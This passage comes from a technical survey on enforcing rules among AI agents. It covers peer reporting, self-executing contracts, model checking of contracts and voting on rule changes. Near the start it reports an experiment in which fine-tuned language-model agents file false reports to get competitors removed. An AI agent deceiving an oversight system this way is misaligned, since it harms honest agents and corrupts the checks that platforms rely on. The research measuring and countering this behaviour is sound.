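|---|---|---|---|
| Social media marketing | Votes from 64 simulated users | Meta's advertising policies | 16 to 64 |
| Chatbot service | Votes between two answers to one request | OpenAI's usage policies and terms | 16 to 64 |
| Fishery | Fish from a shared lake that can collapse | A United Nations code for fisheries | 4 to 20 |

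Each run lasted up to 15 rounds, and half the agents were "bad". Most experiments used the model Qwen3-NEXT-80B-A3B. Ye and Steinhardt made some agents bad by fine-tuning the model on harmful medical advice and insecure code, which are unrelated to marketing or fishing. They made others bad by giving them instructions that ranged from winning at all costs to openly misusing the reports.

Bad agents broke the norms more often than good ones in all three environments. Across transcripts of good and bad agents, GPT-5.4 found at least one violation by 38% of the marketing agents, 62% of the chatbots and 70% of the fishing agents. Only half the agents were bad, so some good chatbots and fishing agents must have broken norms too. The experiments compare ways of handling reports by whom the platform removes, so they show how well each one identifies violators but not how many violations it prevents.

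At first, the platform removed every agent that anybody reported. The fine-tuned bad agents soon filed false reports against rivals, although nobody had trained them to. One reasoned that another agent sold a competing product and that "it's always good to eliminate competition". In the marketing and chatbot scenarios, the platform removed good agents nearly as fast as bad ones. In the fishery, the same bad agents reported mostly real violations, because overfishing by others reduced their own catch. A second model, GPT-OSS-120B, behaved similarly.

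Ye and Steinhardt then tried four ways of handling reports:

- **Checked:** a very small model, Qwen3-0.6B, looks at the accused agent's recent actions, and the platform removes the agent only if the model finds a clear violation.
- **Backfire:** the platform also removes a reporter whose report fails the check.
- **RepVote:** each reporter has a reputation, and the platform checks an accused agent only when the combined reputation of its accusers is high enough.
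- **EscRepVote:** this works like RepVote, but each further false report costs the reporter more.

In EscRepVote, an agent with v valid and f false reports has this reputation:

```
reputation = (2 + v) / (3 + v + 3 f(f+1)/2)
```

A new agent starts at 2/3, which is just enough for its report to trigger a check. One false report lowers this to 1/3 and a second to 1/6. To get back to 2/3, the agent needs 6 valid reports after one false report, 18 after two and 36 after three. In RepVote it would need only 2, 4 and 6, so an agent could regularly hide false reports among valid ones.

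The table gives the scores for the fine-tuned bad agents. A score of 1 is no better than removing agents at random.

| Handling of reports | Marketing | Chatbots | Fishery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove everyone reported | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 |
| Checked | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 |
| Backfire | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 |
| RepVote | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 |
| EscRepVote | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 |

Backfire did worse than chance among the chatbots, because good agents sometimes misjudge a rival and the small model sometimes rejects a true report. Backfire did best against agents explicitly told to misuse reports, scoring 6.83 among the chatbots. EscRepVote came first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations of environment and bad agent, which makes it the safer choice for a designer who doesn't know what kind of agent to expect.

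The peers in these experiments only made accusations, while the platform ran the check and removed the culprit. K, P and Q have no platform, but many of their disputes need less judgement. If Q accuses P of a late return, the signed record can settle the dispute, and a false accusation becomes evidence against Q. They face the same problem as the marketing agents over anything the record doesn't contain, such as P secretly passing on Q's files.

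### Should a breach be possible at all?

Ruan and Zhang (2026), in *AgentCity*, want enforcement to be automatic as far as possible. They consider agents with different owners on the open internet, where nobody can inspect or instruct another party's agent but anybody can read a smart contract on a public blockchain. They therefore treat the contracts as the law, which the agents write and ordinary software carries out. A proposed contract that exceeds fixed limits, for example on its budget, never comes into force, which makes such legislation "impossible, not merely punishable".

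For the disk, this would mean a contract that gives P access, revokes it at the deadline and pays any compensation. P wouldn't need to trust K to honour the grant, and nobody would have to catch violators or collect fines.

Christie, Chopra and Singh, who designed Hercule, object that parties sometimes have good reason to break a contract, and give a physician in an emergency and borrowed hospital supplies as examples. Suppose an unconscious patient never authorized the hospital to share a record that the physician needs. A contract that controls the record will block access, while a norm lets the physician open it and answer for it later. Similarly, if a hospital's patients still depend on ventilators borrowed from another hospital on the day they are due back, returning them on time would be worse than paying for the delay.

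Writing emergencies into a self-executing contract, as its defenders might suggest, works only for emergencies that the parties foresee and the software can detect. If the physician only has to declare an emergency, the rule is no longer self-enforcing, because somebody must check afterwards whether the declaration was true.

Ruan and Zhang's system includes a panel of human adjudicators who can freeze or unfreeze operations and impose sanctions on the people who own the agents. The physician can appeal to this panel, though its decision may come too late to help the patient. The system therefore has an enforcer again, and Ruan and Zhang concede that nothing else protects it if the panel is corrupt and most agents are hostile.

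The case against relying on sanctions is that they can fail as well. Some harm is beyond compensation, and a culprit may have nothing to lose. Ruan and Zhang require a deposit, which deters a breach only if

```
chance of detection × deposit × share forfeited > gain from the breach
```

If P could gain 100 by selling Q's files, but had a 50% chance of being caught and losing half its deposit, the deposit would have to exceed 400 to deter P. Few owners would deposit that much to use a disk for an afternoon. Christie and colleagues' approach suits parties that know each other and expect to deal again, such as hospitals.

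Ruan and Zhang have preregistered an experiment but have not yet chosen its main language model. It will put 200 agents in a shared economy for 200 rounds and compare no rules, rules in the agents' instructions, rules in contracts, and contracts with deposits and adjudication. They predict that agents will comply better with rules in contracts than with rules in instructions, but that is nearly certain wherever the contract makes a breach impossible, so their measures of completed work will be more informative. The simulated adjudicator follows fixed rules, so the experiment won't show how the system copes with an emergency that nobody foresaw.

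Whether prevention or sanctions work better depends on the resource. Prevention suits rules whose conditions a machine can check, where a breach does lasting damage and a wrong refusal does little harm. Payments are an example, since a refused payment can usually go through later but stolen money may never be recovered. Sanctions suit medical records and scarce supplies, where a refusal can do more harm than a breach and the good reasons for a breach are hard to list.

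One agreement can use both. The disk server should refuse a second agent's writes while P has access, but the deadline for P to return the disk can be more flexible. If P is partway through a copy it can't restart, the agreement could let P sign a statement that it is keeping the disk for up to another hour. P would compensate Q and face a heavier penalty if the reason turned out to be false. K would have to extend the lease when it receives the statement. If the statement arrives after the lease has ended and K has granted the disk to Q, the server should refuse P.

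## How is such a contract checked for correctness?

Gates, controllers and penalties enforce whatever rules the parties wrote down, even faulty ones. Under the floor control laws, for example, the chair can't lawfully give the floor to anyone once the agent with the oldest request has had it three times in a row. To find such a fault before they sign, the parties have to state what they expect of the rules and then examine every run that the rules allow.

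For the disk, they would probably want at least these five properties:

| Property | Kind | What would break it |
|---|---|---|
| At most one agent has access | Safety | A state in which both P and Q have access |
| No act is both obligatory and forbidden | Safety | A state in which K must grant the disk to P and must not |
| Every forbidden act brings a sanction | Safety | A step in which K breaks a rule and incurs nothing |
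| K answers every request | Liveness | An endless run in which P's request stays pending |
| No agent starves | Liveness | An endless run in which P keeps asking and never gets the disk |

For contracts in general, Parvizimosaed's *Subcontracting, Assignment, and Substitution* gives payment loopholes and privacy violations as examples of what safety rules out, and the delivery of goods and payment for them as examples of what liveness requires.

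The two kinds of property need different evidence of a violation. A finite run that ends in the bad state or step proves that a safety property fails. But no finite run can prove that K will never answer P, since K could still answer later. Someone who has all the rules in advance can instead look for an endless run in which K never answers. In a system with finitely many states, such a run always contains a loop. If the parties add a deadline, such as an answer within ten minutes, K's promise to answer becomes a safety property.

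Two sensible rules can impose contradictory duties. Suppose K must serve the oldest request and must not grant the disk to the same agent four times in a row. If P has had the disk three times in a row and has the oldest request, K breaks a rule whatever it does. Artikis avoided this by giving the chair's obligation the same conditions as its permission. According to *Model Checking Contracts* (2007), a contract should also not contradict the policies that govern it. If the contract obliges P to delete its copies on return and P's owner requires backups for a year, a check of the contract alone won't find the conflict.

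### The disk, checked by hand

The simple table of seven acts for the disk contains no obligations, prohibitions or sanctions, so only the first property and the last two apply to it. To check the first, one can start with a free disk and no requests, apply every act the table allows, and repeat this for each new state:

| Number of acts | New states |
|---|---|
| 0 | Free |
| 1 | Free with P waiting; free with Q waiting |
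| 2 | Free with both waiting; granted to P; granted to Q |
| 3 | Out with P; out with Q; granted to P with Q waiting; granted to Q with P waiting |
| 4 | Out with P and Q waiting; out with Q and P waiting |

A fifth act leads only to states already in the table. None of the table's 12 states gives two agents access. The single disk variable already guaranteed this, but the same search would also work for a design without one.

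The number of states for n requesting agents follows from two cases. If the disk is free, each agent is either waiting or not, which gives 2ⁿ states. If one agent has access, there are n choices for that agent, two choices for whether it has checked the disk out, and 2ⁿ⁻¹ combinations of requests from the others:

```
disk free:              2^n
one agent has access:   n × 2 × 2^(n-1)  =  n × 2^n
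total:                  (n + 1) × 2^n
```

That gives 12 states for two agents, 32 for three and 11,264 for ten.

The count assumes that an agent with access never has a request pending. One can prove this for any number of agents without listing the states. It is true at the start, when no agent has access. A request can't make it false, because only an agent without access can make one. A grant gives an agent access but also clears its request. The other five acts create neither access nor a request. A property that is true at the start and that no step can make false is called an invariant.

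The disk fails the test for liveness. Suppose it is free and P is waiting:

| Step | Act | Disk | P's request | Q's request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | free | pending | none |
| 1 | Q requests | free | pending | pending |
| 2 | K grants to Q | granted to Q | pending | none |
| 3 | Q checks out | out with Q | pending | none |
| 4 | Q returns | free | pending | none |

After step 4 the state is the same as before step 1, so the agents can repeat these steps forever. Every act would be legal, but P would never get an answer.

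Designers usually exclude such runs with a fairness condition, which is an assumption about how the agents choose among their legal acts. Weak fairness means K must eventually grant the disk to P if it could do so at every moment from some point on. This doesn't exclude the loop, because K can't grant the disk to P while Q has it. Strong fairness means K must eventually grant the disk to P if it keeps getting the chance. In the loop, K gets the chance whenever Q returns the disk, so strong fairness excludes the loop. Strong fairness helps only if the disk keeps becoming free, which requires Q to return it, K to revoke access, or a lease to run out.

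K's power to deny requests creates another loop, which even strong fairness allows. While Q has the disk, P asks for it and K denies the request at once. Q returns the disk, asks again, gets it and checks it out, and then P asks again. K answers every request, but P starves. K never has a chance to grant P the disk because P never has a request pending while the disk is free. The parties can prevent this loop by allowing K to deny requests only while the disk is free.

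A fairness condition is hard to enforce because K can always promise that P's turn will come. A queue is easier to enforce. If K may not grant the disk to Q while an older request is pending, the record will show any grant made out of turn, and a deadline for K's answers covers the case where K does nothing. But the state must then include the order of the requests. When ten agents are waiting for a free disk, the plain rules have one state, while the queue has 10!, or 3,628,800, one for each possible order. Letting the agents take turns in a fixed circle, skipping any that haven't asked, requires far fewer states because the state records whose turn comes next instead of the order of the requests.

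| Requesting agents | Plain rules | With turns (at most) | With a queue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 | 24 | 13 |
| 3 | 32 | 96 | 46 |
| 10 | 11,264 | 112,640 | 29,592,301 |

### Satisfiability and the Causal Calculator

Nobody would check 29 million states by hand. The Causal Calculator can do it, since it already turns C+ rules into a formula whose solutions are runs. Checking a property then becomes a satisfiability problem, which asks whether such a formula has any solution. In outline, the formula for a search of up to m steps is:

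```
Start(s0) and Step(s0, s1) and ... and Step(s(m-1), sm)
and (Bad(s0) or Bad(s1) or ... or Bad(sm))
```

Each solution to the formula is a run of up to m steps that reaches a bad state, so if there is no solution, no such run exists. Four steps are enough for the disk with two agents, because the search by hand found every state within four steps. To find a loop, the formula can require the last state to equal an earlier one. A five-step search would find the loop in which P waits, since that loop begins one request after the start.

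Artikis established two properties of the static floor control protocol, meaning the version whose rules don't change during use. The first is that whenever the floor is free, the chair has the power to assign it to the best candidate. Artikis proved this by hand:

1. Suppose there were a state in which the floor is free, S is the best candidate, and the chair lacks the power to assign the floor to S.
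2. The law on power has exactly those two conditions, a free floor and S as the best candidate, so it causes the chair to have the power.
3. In C+, a state must contain every fact that its static laws cause.
4. The supposed state lacks such a fact, so it isn't a state of the system.

The second property is that a chair always incurs a sanction when it makes a forbidden assignment. Artikis proved this with a query that had the Causal Calculator compute every outcome of such an assignment. One step was enough because the query started from every state that satisfies the laws, including states that no run can reach. This kind of query can therefore also report a violation in a state that never occurs, for example one in which P has the disk and a pending request.

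Both properties hold, but the chair can still get stuck with a free floor that it can't lawfully assign. It keeps its power in that state, as the first property requires, and its duties don't conflict, because it has no obligation to assign the floor. Finding the fault would require checking another property, that whenever the floor is free and somebody is waiting, the chair may lawfully assign it to someone. Each of Artikis's two properties follows almost directly from a single law, while the fault comes from how several laws interact.

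### Model checking and theorem proving

Model checking automatically searches all of a system's states for violations of a stated property. *Formal Verification for Node-Based Visual Scripts Using Symbolic Model Checking* (2021) explains that the number of states grows exponentially with the number of components. Symbolic model checkers such as NuSMV therefore use logical formulas to describe whole sets of states. For the disk with ten agents, 15 yes-or-no variables can describe any of the 11,264 states.

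The designer states the properties in a temporal logic. Two are common. Linear Temporal Logic (LTL) describes single runs, and Computation Tree Logic (CTL) describes the tree of all possible continuations. In CTL, A means "in every run", E "in some run", G "always" and F "eventually". Two formulas about P's request look alike but give different results:

```
AG (P waits -> EF P has access)
AG (P waits -> AF P has access)
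```

The first means that it always remains possible for a waiting P to get the disk. This is true, because at worst K can revoke Q's access and then grant the disk to P. The second means that a waiting P gets the disk whatever happens. This is false because of the loop, which a model checker would report as a counterexample.

LTL can include the fairness condition in the question. "GF" means "again and again without end":

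```
(GF disk is free) and (GF K can grant to P -> GF K grants to P)
-> G (P waits -> F K answers P)
```

This is true for the disk. If K never answered P, the disk would keep becoming free while P was waiting. K would then repeatedly have the chance to grant it to P, and the fairness condition would require K to do so.

The tableau test for Langshaw protocols is a related method that searches a tree of acts. Schneider (2008), in *Specification and Analysis of e-Contracts*, warns that nobody can determine every property a system should satisfy, and that a counterexample may come from a mistake in the specification rather than the design.

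Theorem proving derives properties directly from the rules, as in the proof that an agent with access has no request pending. Its results can cover any number of agents, but somebody has to find the right invariant. *Formal Modeling and Analysis of Legal Contracts using ContractCheck* (2022) describes a tool that analyses agreements for the sale of companies. The tool uses a fully automatic method, partly on the grounds that lawyers would accept it more easily than interactive theorem proving.

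How quickly the states multiply is clear from a recent model of agents that share a document. In Parakhin (2026), in *Token Coherence*, agents built on language models keep their own copies, and each copy is in one of four states: modified, exclusive, shared or invalid. Processors use the same scheme for their memory caches. An agent must obtain exclusive ownership before it writes, and this makes everybody else's copy invalid. Parakhin described the protocol in TLA+, a language for specifying transition systems, and ran its model checker, TLC. With three agents and one document, TLC explored about 2,400 states. It found no deadlock and no violation of the three safety properties:

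- Two agents never hold modified copies at the same time.
- The document's version number never goes down.
- No agent works from a copy that is out of date by more than a fixed limit.

Parakhin believes the properties also hold for ten agents, because the specification treats all agents alike. Parakhin did not check this, however, and concedes that even four or five agents might reveal new problems. The check included no liveness property, so it does not show whether an agent with an invalid copy always gets a new one.

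### Finding a rule instead of checking one

If a rule lets P starve, a program could search for a better one. Huang, Ruan and colleagues (2016), in *Normative Multiagent Systems*, studied how hard this is. They call a rule static if the acts it forbids depend only on the system's current state. A dynamic rule has a state of its own, such as whose turn it is, which changes as the system runs.

Their example has a producer that can serve one customer at a time and two customers that always want its goods. A static rule can either exclude one customer, who then never gets anything, or exclude neither, in which case the producer may serve the same one forever. The same is true of the disk if the rules restrict only K's grants. When P and Q are both waiting, a static rule that favours one lets the other starve. Huang and colleagues show that two dynamic rules, taking turns and a first-come queue,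 both remove the starvation.

Another check is whether a newcomer could work out which of several possible rules is in force by watching what happens. If everyone always wants the same goods, taking turns in a fixed order and using a queue give the same results, so the newcomer can't tell them apart. If it can cancel its request and ask again, it can find out, because it would go to the back of a queue but keep its place in a fixed order.

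| Question | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Does a static rule exist that achieves a given goal? | NP-complete |
| Does a dynamic rule exist that achieves it? | EXPTIME-complete |
| Will a newcomer recognise the rule whatever it does? | Polynomial time |
| Can a newcomer recognise the rule if it acts cleverly? | PSPACE-complete |

A proposed solution to an NP-complete problem is quick to check, but no known method finds one quickly in every case. Every method for solving an EXPTIME-complete problem takes exponentially long on some inputs. PSPACE-complete problems can be solved with a modest amount of memory, but the known methods can take exponentially long.

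The third question is easier to answer than the fourth. For the third, a program searches for two endless runs, under different rules, that look the same to the newcomer, so it only has to follow two runs at a time. For the fourth, it has to track the set of all states that fit what the newcomer has seen, and there can be exponentially many such sets.

The difficulty of finding a rule is measured against the number of states, which more than doubles with each agent added to the disk. These are worst cases, and for a single disk the parties can simply choose a queue. Huang and colleagues also assume that a forbidden act can't happen. Their method therefore can't produce a rule under which K's out-of-turn grant takes effect and K receives a penalty. They leave breakable rules with penalties for future work.

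### Legal contracts in Symboleo

Symboleo is a formal language for legal contracts. In *Specification and Analysis of Legal Contracts with Symboleo*, Parvizimosaed, Sharifi and colleagues describe a contract as a collection of obligations and powers, each with a life cycle like those in Custard. For example, an obligation can be in effect, suspended, fulfilled or violated, and a power can create, change, suspend or end an obligation. One of their tools runs a contract on test scenarios. Another, SymboleoPC, uses the model checker nuXmv, the successor to NuSMV, to prove properties written in LTL or CTL.

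*SymboleoPC* (Parvizimosaed, Roveri and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of an error in a formal contract. A customer orders a computer, which the store must deliver within seven days. The customer must pay the rest of the price after delivery. If the delivery is late, the customer may cancel or take a 5% discount. In the first formal version, the duty to pay the full price began with the delivery, even if it was late. A customer who took the discount after a late delivery therefore owed both the full price and the discounted price, 195% in all. The fix was to make the full price due only if the store had delivered on time.

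The parties can check for such faults by asking, for example, whether the contract always ends, whether the store can incur more than one penalty for the same delay, and whether every clause can come into effect. They can also look for a sequence of events they want to rule out. If they state that no customer can receive the computer and end the contract without paying, a counterexample shows how a customer could do it.

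nuXmv needs a finite model here, so the user has to limit the number of customers, stores and other items. In the example there were two customers, two stores, two addresses and prices from 1,000 to 3,000. The result holds within those limits, and some faults need more participants. In the disk's case, a check with two keepers would never reveal that one removal can restore a grant that another had voided, because that takes a third keeper.

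To see how large a contract the tool can handle, Parvizimosaed and colleagues studied fourteen business contracts with up to 31 obligations and 20 powers, and generated artificial ones of similar sizes. On a laptop, the time to compute all reachable states grew exponentially, and with 32 independent obligations and 16 powers it exceeded the two-hour limit. Another algorithm, IC3, doesn't compute the whole set of states first, and it handled 64 obligations and 64 powers.

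IC3 wasn't always faster, however. The researchers checked 1,000 random LTL properties on a contract with 16 obligations and 12 powers, which took about 45 minutes in total with the older method and 17 hours with IC3. IC3 checked one property in 14 seconds, compared with 301 for the older method, but took over an hour and a half on another that the older method checked in 0.4 seconds. A user may therefore have to try both. A single-disk agreement is much smaller than the contracts tested, but a long contract with hundreds of clauses would probably still be too large to check.

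### What a proof leaves out

A model checker examines the rules and properties as the designer wrote them, and either may be wrong. Someone first has to translate the contract from ordinary language. *A Web-Based Environment for the Specification and Generation of Smart Legal Contracts* (2025) reports that recent tools can automatically translate a customer's changes to certain contract templates, but that a person still translates the template itself. Properties are just as easy to get wrong. One property in the computer example is meant to ensure that the customer pays only after delivery on time, but the printed formula has the form "no delivery until payment", which requires the opposite order.

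The model may also leave out the messages. In Parakhin's protocol, agents learn from messages that their copies are invalid, and these messages take time to arrive. The model of this protocol changes all copies in a single step, so it has no run in which an agent uses an old copy while the message is on its way. Parakhin acknowledges that the model doesn't cover such intermediate states. The table of acts for the disk has the same gap, because a revocation frees the disk immediately. If the designer adds messages in transit and separate records for K and P, a checker will find the run in which P keeps writing after K has granted the disk to Q.

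Parakhin's printed model also leaves out time, although the protocol gives a writer a 30-second lease. In tests on slow cloud machines, the lease sometimes ran out before the language model had finished, and the system discarded a valid write.

A proof about the rules also assumes that the agents act as the model allows. In *On the realizability of contracts in dishonest systems*, Bartoletti, Tuosto and Zunino (2012) study contracts between two parties that may break their promises. They prove that the contract and the acts so far always determine who is at fault, and that the party at fault can correct this in at most two steps of its own. They also prove that no program can decide, for every agent, whether it will keep its contracts whatever the others do.

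An agent can be at fault without meaning to be. Suppose P's program asks Q for a file and waits for it before returning the disk. If Q never answers, P doesn't return the disk on time and is at fault, which a malicious Q could exploit. Bartoletti and colleagues give a test that never passes a dishonest agent but fails some honest ones. P's owner could use it before signing, but K and Q couldn't, because they can't see P's program.

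Finally, the software that runs may differ from the model, so designers can generate one from the other. *Symboleo2SC* presents a tool that turns Symboleo specifications into smart contracts, while *Contract Based Program Models for Software Model Checking* (2025) derives TLA+ and nuXmv models from the structure of a program. In both cases the parties have to trust the translator. Parvizimosaed and colleagues tested SymboleoPC's translation rules and used nuXmv to check its standard modules for events, obligations and powers, but the translator doesn't yet cover operations such as subcontracting.

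A published model may not be the one the checker ran. Parakhin reports that if an agent can gain ownership without invalidating the other copies, two agents can both hold modified copies. The printed specification doesn't allow that outcome, because writing also invalidates all other copies. It also doesn't limit how often an agent may read, and five reads in a row from the start would violate the limit on outdated copies. The file that TLC checked was therefore probably different from the printed one. For the disk, the parties should sign the exact file that the checker examined, along with the list of properties, and repeat the check whenever they change a rule.

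## How can the rules change while the system is running?

Sooner or later the parties will want a different rule. If more agents start sharing the disk, the limit on consecutive grants may need to come down. If many agents break the rules, the others may want to serve compliant agents first. K, P and Q have no common owner who could edit the rules, and K can't change the agreement alone. The agreement therefore has to specify who may change it and by what procedure. Otherwise every change needs a new agreement that all of them sign, and any one of them can block it.

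### Twenty-four versions of one protocol

Artikis extended the floor control protocol so that agents can change some of its rules while they share the resource. Most rules form a fixed core. Three are adjustable, and the designer writes all their possible settings in advance:

| Adjustable rule | Settings |
|---|---|
| Who is the best candidate for the floor | The earliest request; a random choice among the requests; a subject that wants a particular type of use; a subject without sanctions |
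| How many times in a row the chair may give one subject the floor | 3; 6; 9 |
| What the holder may ask the server to do | Any type of use; only the type it named in its request |

Three adjustable rules with four, three and two settings give 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 versions of the rules. A variable in the state records which version is in force, and each law for an adjustable rule has that variable among its conditions. The agents only have to change the variable to change the rules, but they can't adopt a rule the designer didn't think of.

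Three of the 24 versions are off limits, meaning that nobody has the power to propose them. They combine priority for a particular type of use with permission for any type, so a subject could claim to need the favoured type, get the floor early, and then do something else with it. Since all the versions are known beforehand, the designer can check each with the Causal Calculator before the system starts, and the agents don't have to prove anything while they work.

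This filter catches only the faults that the designer looks for. It doesn't exclude any of the six versions that favour the earliest request, although in at least those six the chair can reach a point where it can't lawfully give the floor to anyone. The agents can resolve this by changing the rules while the system runs. If P has had the disk three times in a row and has the oldest request, the agents can raise the limit to six, and K can then lawfully grant P the disk again.

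### One proposal from start to finish

Any subject except the chair may propose a new version of the rules, provided that the version isn't off limits, differs from the current one, and no vote on that level is already under way. The proposal lapses unless another subject seconds it. If it is seconded and nobody objects, the new version takes effect at once. If somebody objects, the proposer and the objector argue, and then the subjects vote, except for those with a sanction against them. The chair of the floor also chairs the vote, and the new version then takes effect only when the chair declares the motion carried.

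With only two subjects, P and Q, this gives each a veto. A chair can also block a change by never declaring the result, so K, P and Q would do better to sign their votes and let anyone count them.

The agents can also vote on the required majority, which is itself a rule. Artikis's example has three levels. At level 0 the agents share the resource, at level 1 they vote on the rules of level 0, and at level 2 they vote on the majority that level 1 requires. The rules of level 2 are fixed, because there has to be a last level.

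The example run has a chair and six subjects. At the start, the earliest request wins, and votes on both levels need a 75% majority.

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 to 8 | Subjects 1, 2, 3 and 5 request the floor, in that order |
| 14 | Subject 3 proposes that level 1 should need only a simple majority |
| 16 to 17 | Subject 1 objects, and subject 5 seconds the proposal |
| 28 to 31 | Five subjects vote for it and one against, and the chair declares it carried |
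| 35 | Subject 5 proposes choosing the best candidate at random |
| 36 to 39 | Subject 3 seconds this, and subject 2 objects |
| 51 to 54 | Three subjects vote for it and two against, and the chair declares it carried |
| 58 | The chair gives the floor to subject 3 |

Subjects 3 and 5 wanted the floor sooner than the queue would have given it to them. They lowered the required majority first so that the second change would need fewer votes. That change passed with three votes out of five, or 60%, which would have failed under the old rule. Subject 2, who had voted for the lower majority, was outvoted on the second change.

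### Keeping changes small

Subject 5 didn't vote at the end because it had incurred a sanction. It had the power to propose the random choice but not the permission, just as K has the power to grant the disk out of turn but not the permission. Permission to propose depends on two tests.

The test of distance favours gradual change. The designer gives every setting a number and uses these numbers to measure how far apart two versions of the rules are. Suppose the limits 3, 6 and 9 have the numbers 0, 1 and 2, the other two rules stay the same, and the allowed distance is 1. The agents may then go from 3 to 6 and later from 6 to 9, but nobody may propose going directly from 3 to 9. The allowed distance can also change, for example when conditions shift so much that small steps are too slow. The numbers make sense for the limits but are rather arbitrary for the choice of candidate, where "random"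 is no closer to "earliest request" than "no sanctions" is.

The test of usefulness compares how well the system is expected to work under each version, measured, for example, by the average wait for the floor. A proposal passes if the new version reaches a minimum or improves on the current one. Subject 5's proposal did neither. When the current version falls below the minimum, any subject that is allowed to propose a better one must do so. Artikis used simple made-up rules to produce the expected figures. Carr's *Executable specification of adaptive open norm-governed computational systems* treats the problem of obtaining them at length, and lets agents calculate the expected benefit of a whole strategy for changing the rules as conditions vary.

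Neither test can stop a change. A forbidden proposal that wins the vote still takes effect, and the proposer receives a penalty, in this case the loss of one vote.

Artikis used the Causal Calculator to establish three properties of the adjustable protocol:

- In the version that favours one type of use, limits consecutive grants to nine and holds subjects to the type they named, the holder never has permission for another type.
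- No agent is ever both obliged and forbidden to propose a change.
- When a chair with the power to do so declares a motion carried, the version always changes.

The second follows almost immediately, because the law that creates the obligation has the permission among its conditions. None of the three covers what happened to subject 2. To prevent that, the required majority would have to be harder to change than the rules it protects.

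### Ostrom's principles as executable rules

The political economist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that had managed shared resources, such as fisheries and irrigation systems, for generations, and found that their rules came in layers. An earlier paper by Pitt, Schaumeier and Artikis gives two reasons why the layers matter for change. First, people change the lower rules within a fixed set of higher ones. Second, the higher rules are harder to change, so everyone knows roughly what to expect from the others.

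In the run above, the upper layer was no harder to change than the lower one, since both needed 75%. If level 2 had required unanimity, subject 1's vote would have kept the old majority in place, and the random choice would have failed. To decide which rules should be hard to change, Ghoroghi proposes comparing the worst harm an easy change could do, typically to parties who are absent or haven't joined yet, with the worst harm from being stuck with a rigid rule. For the disk, the rule that at most one agent has access belongs in the protected layer, and the order of the queue belongs in the ordinary one.

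Ostrom also identified eight principles that communities with lasting institutions had in common. Pitt, Schaumeier and Artikis, in *Axiomatisation of Socio-Economic Principles for Self-Organising Institutions* (2012), wrote six of them as rules in the event calculus. They argue that in a system with scarce resources, no central control and agents that make mistakes or cheat, it matters less that the allocation is optimal than that the system for allocating endures. Applied to the disk, the six principles would look like this:

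| Principle | For the disk |
|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | Only agents with a recorded membership have the power to request |
| Rules that fit local conditions | The order of service suits the jobs and the number of agents |
| Those affected take part in changing the rules | P and Q vote on the order of service |
| Monitoring | Somebody accountable to the members checks the server's log |
| Graduated sanctions | A first late return costs less than a third one |
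| Cheap ways to settle disputes | An agent can appeal against a sanction without leaving the group |

The other two principles are that outside authorities should respect the members' right to make their own rules, and that large systems should consist of smaller ones nested inside each other.

Each row becomes one or more rules about what an act initiates. In the same style, a rule for the third row could be:

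```
declare(C, M) initiates order_of_service = M at T
    if power_declare(C) holds at T
    and votes_for(M) > votes_against(M) at T
```

If the rules treat the order of service as a fact that an act can change, like who holds the disk, a program can compute from the record of acts which order applied at any time.

Pitt and colleagues built a simulated institution that runs on these rules and studied how long it lasted and whether it kept its members. They concluded that the principles were necessary and sufficient for such an institution to endure. Their results can support this strong conclusion for the kinds of agent and resource they programmed, but an agent that looks for gaps in the rules may behave quite differently. *Social and Asocial Learning in Collective Action Problems* addresses part of this problem by examining when agents learn to comply with such an institution and when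 their learning makes it fail.

### When a wider permission breaks a workflow

A vote settles which rule applies from now on, but not what happens to permissions that agents got under the old rule and are still using. Artikis leaves the designer to specify whether a rule's earlier effects disappear along with it, and mentions work by Governatori and colleagues that formalises both choices.

It might seem that at least an amendment that only adds permissions is harmless. Shivakumar, Priya and Gao (2026), in *Agenra*, show that this is wrong when permissions get used up. Suppose P may delete two old files from the disk, A and B, once each. The permissions form an ordered list, here called a ledger, with a count of the uses left. For each request, the server goes down the list and charges the first permission that fits and has a use left. The parties now widen the first permission from "B" to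 "A or B":

| What P does | Old ledger: (1) B once, (2) A once | New ledger: (1) A or B once, (2) A once |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes B, then A | Both allowed | Both allowed |
| Deletes A, then B | Both allowed | The server refuses B |
| Deletes A twice | The server refuses the second | Both allowed |

In the second row, deleting A uses up the widened permission, and the remaining one doesn't cover B. The amendment breaks a job that used to work and also allows something the parties never intended. Neither checking requests one at a time nor testing them in the order B, A would have revealed this.

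No server can always choose the right permission to use up by looking only at past requests. Suppose P may delete A or B, once, and may also delete A or C, once. If P asks to delete A, using up the first permission stops P from deleting B later, and using up the second stops P from deleting C. The server doesn't know which one P will want to delete. Barth and Mitchell proved this result for digital licences in 2006.

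Shivakumar and colleagues therefore leave the server as it is and check the amendment. They ask whether the new ledger still allows every sequence of requests that the old one allowed. To answer this for sequences of any length, they look for a relation between the counts in the two ledgers that holds at the start. Whenever the relation holds and the old ledger's counts are sufficient for a request, the new ledger's counts must be sufficient too, and the relation must still hold afterwards.

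For an amendment that only raises the number of uses, the relation is that every permission has at least as many uses left in the new ledger as in the old. If the old ledger charges permission 5, the new ledger still has a use of it left, so it charges either permission 5 or an earlier one that also fits.

1. If it charges number 5, both counts fall by one, and the relation still holds.
2. If it charges an earlier one, say number 2, the old ledger must have had no uses of number 2 left, since it would otherwise have charged that one itself. The new count can fall by one and still be at least zero, so the relation holds here too.

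Adding a permission at the end of the list is safe in the same sense, and so is swapping two adjacent rules if no single request could match both. For other amendments to ledgers with limited uses, a Python program proposes a relation, and a checker written in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, tests every possible step. Widening B to "A or B" fails.

Lean also proves that the guarantee carries over to the whole program that checks an agent's calls, including calls that fail, approvals by a human reviewer, and addresses that the agent looks up during the task. The proofs assume that:

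- the agent makes one call at a time,
- outside services return the same results under both ledgers,
- the Python code that passes calls to Lean is correct, and
- tools do only what their descriptions state.

They also concern tasks that begin afresh under each ledger, so they don't cover an amendment that arrives after P has deleted A but before it has deleted B. The parties could avoid this case by letting P finish under the old ledger.

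The researchers wrote 51 amendments to test the checker. It approved all 21 that preserved every old sequence and none of the 30 that didn't. Each check takes about a tenth of a second. The checker also approved a real change, in which the app builder Dyad raised its free quota from five messages to ten. Most of the amendments are the researchers' own, so the results don't show how often real amendments would pass.

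An amendment must be checked for safety as well as for whether it preserves old workflows. For example, if the parties add a second permission to delete A at the end of the list, every old sequence still works, but P can now delete A twice.

### Every outstanding duty needs a settlement

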